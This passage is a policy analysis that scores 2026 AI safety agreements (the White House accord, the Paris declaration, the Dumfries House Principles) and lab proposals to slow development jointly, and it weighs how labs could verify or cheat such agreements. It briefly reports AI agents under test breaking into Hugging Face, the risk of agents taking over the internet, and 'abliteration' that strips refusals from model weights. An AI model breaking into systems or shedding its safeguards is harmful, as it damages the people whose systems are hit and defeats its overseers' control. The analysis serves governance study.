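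In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). A group this senior could ask the companies for their audit results, but the accord gives it no right to see them. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The six signatories are all American, so the accord does nothing to reassure a lab that worries about Chinese rivals.

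By early December 2026 there was little public sign that the accord had changed what the companies do. None of the six had prominently announced an auditor or a new board committee under its terms, though they may have acted privately, and the accord set no deadline. These two promises are fairly easy to check, because a company can name its auditor and its committee members without revealing anything useful to attackers. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic also have public shareholders, and listed companies normally disclose their board committees. If a company continued to announce neither, that would be some evidence that it had done little.

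### Testing predictions 1 and 2

Prediction 1 was that agreements are stronger where a law is more likely. A law seemed unlikely here because the president opposed legislation, Congress was deadlocked, and a single objection stopped the Warner bill. This evidence doesn't depend on the accord's wording. The prediction therefore implies a weak text, and the accord omits both of the bill's main demands. A lab with reason to fear the bill might have partly met those demands to make the bill seem unnecessary.

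It is less clear whether labs had more to fear in 2026 than in 2023. Congress was not close to passing an AI law in either year, but in 2023 President Biden said he wanted one. By 2026 the Senate had a specific bill and the public had seen serious incidents, but the president opposed legislation. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models also showed that the government could hurt a lab without a new law. That threat doesn't seem to have strengthened the accord's text, perhaps because hiring an auditor doesn't protect a company from an export-control order.

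The accord's lack of government testing fits prediction 2, that a text everyone has to accept will suit the most reluctant signatory. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had already agreed to such testing by May, so a text for those four could easily have included it. Meta and Nvidia had not, and getting them to sign seems to have required leaving it out, although Trump may simply have thought that his executive order already covered testing.

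The accord may have no limit on dangerous models because nobody in the negotiations pressed for one. A promise to stop would have clashed with an event meant to celebrate American progress in AI, and it would have reminded the labs of a commitment that some of them had since loosened. The toughest-firm principle doesn't explain the omission. All six companies had already promised in Seoul to stop at thresholds of their own choosing, so even the most reluctant of them could have repeated that promise without giving up anything new.

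### Strength score

The accord scores 2 out of 10, one point less than the 2023 commitments. It gets 1 point for duties because it describes four layers of checks but sets no dates. It gets 1 for outside checks because each company picks its own auditor and decides what the auditor examines. It gets 0 for a limit because no finding obliges a company to hold back a model. It gets 0 for disclosure because the companies did not promise to report anything to anyone outside the company, whereas the 2023 signatories promised public reports on new models. It also gets 0 for breach and exit because a company can ignore or leave the accord without penalty. A more lenient reader might count the reports to independent directors as disclosure, which would raise the total to 3.

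## The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, six weeks after the White House accord, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. Nine governments and nine companies signed the declaration. The US government did not, although several of the most important labs that signed are American. None of the signing governments had the power to issue anything like the export-control order that led Anthropic to shut down its best models in June.

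The press reported different numbers of signatories because the list kept changing. An early list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six governments and ten companies, with a note that officials were still updating it. The later official list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine of each. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits the Japanese lab Sakana AI.

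### The three commitments

The first commitment is to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories want shared technical standards and testing tools, focused on hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over models. They also agreed to set up a public repository and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier to compare labs. But each signatory apparently decides which findings are sensitive, and findings about dangerous abilities are the most likely to stay private.

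The second commitment is that everyone involved in AI is accountable according to their role. It contains most of the labs' individual duties and the strictest sentence in the declaration, which is about compliance with national safety standards.

The third is to share information about incidents and give early warning of new threats. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadlines, so a lab would not have to warn anyone by a particular date after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, gives a lab between 2 and 15 days to make its first report. OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face, signed the declaration, as did Hugging Face.

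The declaration's verbs matter because some clauses commit the signatories to act, while others only record that they consider something important.

| Who | What they commit or agree to do | What they only recognise or acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| States and labs together | Build the evaluation framework, publish non-sensitive findings, ensure compliance with national standards | The value of better incident reporting |
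| States | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | The need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| Labs | Disclose models' abilities, limitations and known risks; support outside evaluation, with qualifiers; build shutdown mechanisms; work on a governance structure with independent oversight | The danger of people removing safeguards from models; the importance of monitoring, internal testing and protection for internal researchers |

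The states' firmest promise, a government office that lab employees can contact, could make breaches easier to discover. Employees could go there if executives dismissed their warnings, as reportedly happened at OpenAI. But an office in Paris or Ottawa offers limited protection to someone whose employer is in San Francisco, because neither government can easily stop an American company from firing its staff.

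The clause on responsibility for damage also serves the labs. Its stated aims are to protect victims and give AI companies legal certainty, and the states do not promise to pass any law.

### The qualifiers on outside testing

The labs promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Later in the same sentence, they add "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

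The first phrase lets a lab decide when outside testing is worthwhile, although it implies that more dangerous models deserve more testing. The second phrase weakens the promise further because it ties future testing to what labs already do. A lab that gives evaluators two weeks with a finished model could call a request for two months inconsistent with its practice. In September, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Two months later, Anthropic and the British government both signed the declaration, which would have allowed the same refusal.

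The phrase may have an innocent purpose. Labs have confidential testing agreements with governments, including the US government, and could not promise outsiders access that would breach them. But it covers "practices" as well as "arrangements", so it also protects things a lab does without being bound by contract.

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI governance. In one, published in September with more than 200 signatures, the AI Evaluator Forum called for the conditions of credible evaluation to be increasingly standardised, codified and enforced. In another, researchers at two American think tanks asked for shared standards so that results would be comparable between countries. The Paris signatories took up the second request in their common framework, but did little about enforcement.

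### The promise to follow national standards

The strictest sentence has no such qualifiers. It commits the signatories to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have set or recognised. The commitment covers a model's whole life and includes oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation.

How much the sentence adds depends on which standards exist. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, labs have to obey the EU's AI Act whether or not they signed. In a country with no standard for frontier models, labs have nothing to comply with. The Seoul commitments had a similar gap, because they referred to international agreements on thresholds that governments had not yet reached.

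The sentence could matter more later, because an authority can recognise an existing technical standard without a new law, and the labs would already have promised to follow it. If Britain recognised a standard that required 30 days of outside testing before release, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft would find it awkward to ignore.

The labs would still have several ways to avoid complying. The declaration doesn't specify whose standards apply to which lab, so an American company could argue that its competent authority is in Washington. It could also point to the qualifiers on outside testing, since lawyers often treat a specific clause as an exception to a general one. And because states and labs jointly promise to "ensure" compliance, each can regard it as partly the other's job.

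### The shutdown mechanisms

Labs also commit to building "fail-safe mechanisms" that let them shut down any model operations "within their control". The promise covers models still in training and those that only the lab's staff use. It would also cover models that a lab is still testing, like the ones behind the July break-in. This improves on the White House commitments of 2023, whose testing and reporting promises concerned new releases.

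The labs promise to have a way to restrict or stop a model, but they do not promise to use it. The declaration sets no level of danger at which a lab must stop a model, and no outsider can order a shutdown. The examples it gives are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a lab could perhaps satisfy the clause with a mechanism that only limits what a model can do. Any such mechanism also depends on someone noticing the problem in time, and the labs recognise the importance of real-time monitoring but do not promise to do it.

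The words "within their control" exclude copies that other people run, whether they downloaded or stole the weights. The clause that comes closest to covering open models concerns "abliteration", a way of altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The labs acknowledge this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models, but they don't promise to do anything about it.

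Labs give up little by keeping this promise. They need to be able to stop their models anyway, if only to fix faults, and a shutdown switch does not reduce sales until someone uses it. In the illustrative model, the promise would add little to the safeguard level s.

### Who signed and who stayed away

The nine governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Some of the companies probably have few duties under the declaration, because most of the labs' promises apply to "developers of frontier models". Synthesia, for example, makes videos with AI presenters.

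Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Britain signed, even though Google's main AI lab, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits.

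Prediction 2 is that a text signed only by willing labs should be stricter than one for the whole industry. The Paris declaration supports this only weakly. It scores 3 for strength, one point above the September accord but two points below the Seoul commitments, both of which Google and Meta signed.

The illustrative model may explain why leaving out reluctant labs gained so little. Without the threat of a law, an even split gives a level of half the signing benefit w. If the most reluctant lab has a w of 0.2, the signed level is 0.1. If that lab stays away and the next one has a w of 1, the level rises to 0.5. A 20 per cent chance of a law would raise the level to 2.3 even with the reluctant lab included. Refusing to sign in Paris did not make a law more likely, and the AI Act applied to labs whether or not they signed.

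The companies that signed were not all equally willing. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish the weights of some of their models, and Hugging Face hosts other people's. A firm duty to prevent the removal of safeguards would have fallen mainly on companies like these. The soft wording on abliteration is therefore consistent with the toughest-firm principle, though the governments may also have wanted to protect open models. The hosts may also have kept the text mild to attract others who had not signed, since the list remained open to new endorsements, but this is a guess because the drafts are not public.

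Google fits the prediction poorly. It had accepted stricter terms in the EU's code and given US testers access to its models, so it was not clearly the most reluctant lab. It may have declined to sign for political reasons, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed even though their government did not. Meta fits better because it refused the code and held out longer than its main rivals on government testing.

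The White House was able to do more than the Paris hosts after the signing. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Trump's AI task force and the labs have agreed deadlines for the accord. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December, and internal controls and independent committees by 31 January 2027. The penalty for missing these deadlines is unknown. Still, the accord gained them within ten weeks of the signing, which suggests that a sponsor with power over the labs can strengthen a weak text after it is signed.

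### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III, the host of the next agreement, had even less power, since a British monarch has no practical power to regulate companies. In September, he invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. Before the meeting, an official told Politico that the King would not offer his own views. His aim was to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate", according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*.

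The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions of international affairs, then ran confidential talks to develop the text, which it published on 4 December at a reception in Buckingham Palace. LaCasse reports that the King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but nobody outside the talks knows which proposals the companies resisted. Unlike the government in the bargaining models, the King had no minimum level of safeguards to defend, though the academics and campaigners who took part may have had one.

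The list of signatories is not entirely clear. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies and Amazon as contributors, without using the word "signatory".

| Company | White House accord, September | Paris declaration, November | Dumfries House Principles, December |
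|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Contributed |
| Google, Nvidia | Signed | Did not sign | Contributed |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed | Contributed |
| Meta, xAI | Signed | Did not sign | Not named |

The ten principles are broad. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists them, and they cover subjects as varied as AI's importance to human progress and its benefits for education. The principles closest to safety say that prudence at the frontier is "common sense", that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The accompanying practical implications are a little more specific. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in major decisions about their health or education, and children need protection from manipulation.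 The declaration has no penalty for breaking it and nobody to monitor compliance.

The Ditchley Foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Google backed the principles less than four weeks after it was missing from the Paris list. This fits the theory, since a text that requires almost nothing gives a reluctant lab little reason to stay out.

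The King could offer prestige, which is part of the signing benefit w. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that a visit to Buckingham Palace has "a certain sort of cachet" (ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026)). After the reception, only embarrassment deters a breach, and vague principles are hard to break visibly. Thesis9 argues that campaigners can still quote them against a company that, for instance, removes any way to appeal to a human.

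The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on acting as if they alone decide what happens. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who attended the reception, is separately seeking a global agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies. He hopes leaders will ratify it at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, but has warned that waiting until then would be too slow.

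### Strength scores

The Paris declaration scores 3 out of 10 and the Dumfries House Principles score 1.

| Question | Paris declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and dated duty | 1: several duties, no dates | 1: general duties only |
| Limit at which a lab must stop | 0: a shutdown mechanism, but no rule on when to use it | 0: prudence, with no limit |
| Outside checks | 1: "where appropriate" | 0: none |
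| Disclosure | 1: labs must disclose known risks, but the text doesn't specify to whom | 0: "transparent", with nothing named |
| Cost of breach or exit | 0: no penalty | 0: no penalty |

A more lenient reader could count the shutdown mechanism as a limit that each lab sets for itself, which would raise the Paris score to 4. If national authorities recognised a standard with compulsory testing and the labs accepted that it applied to them, outside checks would score 2 points. A stricter reader might give the Dumfries House Principles 0, because they describe values more than tasks.

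## Labs' proposals to slow down together

In September 2026 the heads of several labs said publicly that the industry should slow down. They were now bargaining with each other as well as with governments, and their alternative to a deal was to keep racing.

Some of the pressure came from the labs' own staff. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day Dario Amodei of Anthropic published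 a plan for the whole industry. By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had backed the idea, as Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against it two days earlier.

### Why a lab may want a joint limit but not move first

Suppose two equal labs each choose whether to race or slow down. If both make the same choice, each earns 6 points from sales. If only one races, it wins most customers and earns 10, while the other earns 2. An accident with either lab's models would hurt both, through lawsuits, lost trust or worse. The expected loss to each is 1 point if both slow down, 3 if one races and 4 if both race. The table lists lab A's payoff first.

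| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| Lab A races | 7, −1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B slows down, lab A gets 7 points by racing and 5 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and −1 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 instead of the 5 they would get if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A binding joint limit would give each lab 3 points more than the race, but a lab that slowed down alone would lose 3 points and its rival would gain 5.

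With these numbers, a lab would still be better off moving first if that were more than 50% likely to make its rival follow. Amodei thinks rivals often do follow. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

A lab that cares mainly about how AI turns out for the world may be unwilling to stop alone but willing to slow down with others. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley imagined a lab that sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. That lab would not want to stop alone. But if a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90 per cent, the lab would have no reason to cheat, since racing ahead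 would lower the chance to 80. It would only need to know that the others were really slowing down.

Dearnaley reads Anthropic as asking every frontier lab, including its own, to slow down, while refusing to stop alone unless it thought disaster inevitable. The competitor appendix in Anthropic's policy follows similar logic. But a lab tempted to cheat would also have reason to describe itself in these terms, so its rivals can't rely on its statements alone.

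### Anthropic's plan and its own first steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI models had begun to speed up the building of the next models (recursive self-improvement), so models could improve faster than people could learn to understand and control them. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

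His plan starts with each lab giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, since it could do that alone.

On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei outlined a federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposed terms at length. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps.

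| Subject | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants a law to require of every frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with evaluators inside the company | The same access at every lab, plus mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license |
| Wait before a new model helps to improve future ones | 14 days, "as an experiment" | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen |
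| Holding back a model | Delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | The government could block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk |

Anthropic moved the start of its next run from November to January, delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It did so mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its makers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

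The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he wants for everybody. The payoff table would lead one to expect this, since a lab that waits alone has to lose less from the delay than it gains in reputation. That gain may be real. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), though they had been volatile since the listing.

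Rivals have promised only a weaker version of the evaluators, through the company-chosen auditors in the White House accord.

### How much time the steps would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, has built a model of how AI might automate AI research. The group estimates a policy's effect by comparing when AI would reach certain abilities with and without the policy. The inputs are very uncertain, so Lifland gives the median of a wide range of results.

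By this method, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed only the training run and is continuing its other research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than one started in November. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even doubled it would be less than a week.

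Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect, because the delay recurs with every model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate how much this would delay superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
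|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The figures for 14 days are based on the lab keeping up the wait throughout the period when AI is automating research. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 14-day wait would gain about a tenth of a year and a 60-day wait about a third of a year.

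Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticises the 14-day wait, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. Lifland is kinder, calling the wait "non-negligible" and useful as practice for longer ones. The critics and Amodei mostly disagree about how much time safety research needs. Lifland expects it to need many years, which would make all of these measures far too small.

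### OpenAI's ceiling

OpenAI has also slowed down alone. In the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would need safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

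Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of text, and lower scores mean better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI tests its models on company code that it keeps out of their training, and plots the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

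Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would commit to not crossing common limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements. Numerical limits have an advantage in bargaining because labs can argue much longer about whether safeguards are adequate than about whether a measurement has crossed a limit.

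On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's loss figures and raised two objections. Each lab tests its models on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. A cap on pretraining would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers, and Kaplan thinks this "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities because of differences in their training after pretraining.

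The first objection looks easier to answer than the second. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the labs. But they also find it plausible that later training alone could make today's pretrained models able to automate AI research, which supports Kaplan's position. They still favour the proposal because a first standard, even one with gaps, would give labs something to improve.

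They also warn that while the cap holds, labs would go on discovering better training methods without using them, so a lab that broke the agreement could make up the lost progress very quickly. In the payoff table, the reward for cheating would grow with every month the agreement lasted.

The form of the limit also affects who gains from it. If lab A is at 90 on some scale of capability and lab B is at 80, a ceiling at 90 stops A and lets B catch up. If both labs instead delay their next models by the same amount of time, A keeps its lead. A leader should therefore prefer waits, and a follower should prefer a ceiling. Karpf (2026), who objected to letting the industry police itself, wrote in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. Anthropic has since proposed a wait and OpenAI a ceiling, so each has proposed the form that suits its position. This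 may be a coincidence, since Pachocki listed four weaknesses of his measure, including the difficulty of comparing labs, and a company seeking only an advantage would have had little reason to do that.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Suppose the two labs in the payoff table agree to slow down, and each will go back to racing if it catches the other cheating. A lab that cheats gets 7 points a month until its rival finds out and 2 points a month afterwards, instead of a steady 5. If a lab values next month's payoff at 90 per cent of this month's, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least nine months. At 80 per cent, five months is enough.

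This calculation assumes that both labs resume the race as equals. When AI does much of the research, a hidden lead of a few months might be decisive, and the other lab would then resume racing too late to catch up. Inspectors would therefore have to discover cheating within weeks.

Amodei's main answer is evaluators who work inside the labs, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a supplement for waiting periods. Before using a new version of a model, a lab would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the version's exact weights. The lab could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. It could not secretly swap in a different version later, because the fingerprint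 would not match. The hash would not reveal a version that the lab never filed, so someone would also have to check what runs on the lab's computers.

A perplexity limit is easier to cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but would have to read the lab's training code and data to find subtler ones.

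Outsiders can't yet check even the delay Anthropic announced. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose such a trick. The evaluators inside Anthropic could probably answer the question if they were free to publish what they saw.

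### Labs outside the agreement

The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three proposals for slowing down that the industry has discussed. It predicts that the company will find it very hard to get every frontier lab to agree. Parekh's list of executives who backed Amodei in September includes nobody from Meta. If one lab near the frontier stays out, it gets the 7 points in the payoff table, and the careful labs can't make up for its absence.

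Slowing down together is harder with Chinese labs. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is less than the extra year or two he hoped for in September. A slowdown that long would use up the lead unless China slowed down too or American policy held China back. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

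Lifland doubts that this is enough. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown might also slow Chinese labs directly. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so a slowdown would leave them less to copy. How much this would slow them is uncertain, and the effect would shrink as they came to depend less on American models.

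### Whether labs may lawfully agree to slow down

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between labs are "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law is the obvious difficulty. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to hold back better products looks much like a cartel's promise to restrict supply.

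Safety is not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. European competition law explicitly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, with an exception for some that benefit consumers. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding over how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases.

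The labs could argue that, unlike the carmakers, who held back a safeguard, they would be delaying something dangerous. Industries also often set joint safety standards lawfully, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. A common testing standard that any lab could join would therefore carry fairly little legal risk. A ceiling on capabilities would be much riskier, because it directly limits how good a product may be.

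A lab may legally slow down alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Labs may also lobby together for a law, because the courts protect lobbying as a form of petitioning the government. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is less clearly legal. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a call with analysts to invite its rival to end a price war, although no agreement followed.

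The government could remove the antitrust risk. Congress could pass an exemption, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to make supervised agreements for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would protect them less, because states and private companies could still sue. The labs therefore need protection that only the government can give, and it could ask for stricter terms in return.

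### Anthropic's draft bill

A law binding every lab would avoid the antitrust problem. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

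The word "imminent" sets a high bar. Officials would have to prove the danger in court before any harm had occurred, using evidence that mostly belonged to the lab. If evaluators didn't need licences, a lab could look for a lenient evaluator.

The override of state laws may have been worth the most to the labs. Suppose the federal law requires safeguards at level 4, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the states will later raise them to 8. A lab can then expect a level of 5.2 without the override and 4 with it. The override also makes a weak federal law less attractive to the labs' critics, because states could no longer go further. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

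By the end of November, Amodei's public position was closer to the critics' on all of these points. He wanted government agencies or testers they license to examine models, and the government to be able to block models through a defined administrative process. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports his view that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. The text that Anthropic next gives to Congress will be a better test of his position, since an essay is easier to write than a bill.

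Prediction 5 was that labs that fear rivals ask for binding law, and Anthropic fits it well. Amodei cites a commercial "race to the bottom" as a danger, and he asks for all labs to wait at least four times as long as Anthropic agrees to wait alone. The other motive that Lyon and Maxwell suggest, raising rivals' costs, fits the October draft poorly. Expensive licences and strict approvals would hurt small competitors most, and the draft had neither. It looks more like an attempt to get a law that everyone, including Anthropic, could easily accept, so a lab that asks for a binding law doesn't necessarily want a strict one.

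### Strength scores

Anthropic's voluntary steps score 4 out of 10, and OpenAI's proposed limits score 2. The last column shows what the law Amodei outlined would score if Congress passed it unchanged.

| Question | Anthropic's own steps | OpenAI's proposed limits | Amodei's outline of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and dated duty | 1: a 14-day wait, but only as an experiment | 1: common limits, with no date | 2: a wait of 60 to 90 days |
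| Limit at which a lab must stop | 1: Anthropic judges which models have to wait | 1: the labs set the limits | 2: the government can block a model |
| Outside checks | 1: evaluators inside the lab, whom it chooses | 0: no outside verifier | 2: agencies or testers they license |
| Disclosure | 1: evaluators report incidents, but the plan doesn't specify to whom | 0: none required | 2: public reports of serious incidents |
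| Cost of breach or exit | 0: no penalty | 0: no penalty | 1: liability remains, but no stated penalty |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 9 |

A stricter reader would give Anthropic's steps no point for a limit, making the total 3, because the wait restricts only one use of a model and ends after two weeks.

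## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases contain nine texts with a strength score, because one case covers both the Paris declaration and the Dumfries House Principles, and another covers separate proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table leaves out the law that Dario Amodei outlined, since a lab could not decline it.

| Text | Strength score | Threat of a law at signing | Who signed | What outsiders know about compliance |
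|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 3 | Low: no AI bill was close to passing | 16 companies, in three rounds | Public proof for 53 per cent of indicators on average |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 5 | Low: the hosts threatened none | 20 companies from several continents | 12 published a framework, 6 of them with all three promised elements |
| EU code of practice (2025) | 8 | Certain: the EU had already passed the AI Act | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter | Mostly confidential; no fines by early December 2026 |
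| US testing framework (2026) | 3, on its public wording | Low, but officials had used export controls against a lab | No public list | One clear public case, OpenAI's Astra |
| White House accord (2026) | 2 | Low: one objection blocked the Senate bill | 6 American companies | Little so far; first deadline 31 December |
| Paris declaration (2026) | 3 | Low: signing did not affect any law | 9 governments and 9 companies | Too early |
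| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | 1 | None: the host could not legislate | 6 companies contributed | Too early |
| Anthropic's own steps (2026) | 4 | Uncertain: Congress had bills before it | Anthropic alone | Outsiders can't confirm the delay |
| OpenAI's proposed limits (2026) | 2 | Uncertain, for the same reason | Nobody yet | Nothing to measure |

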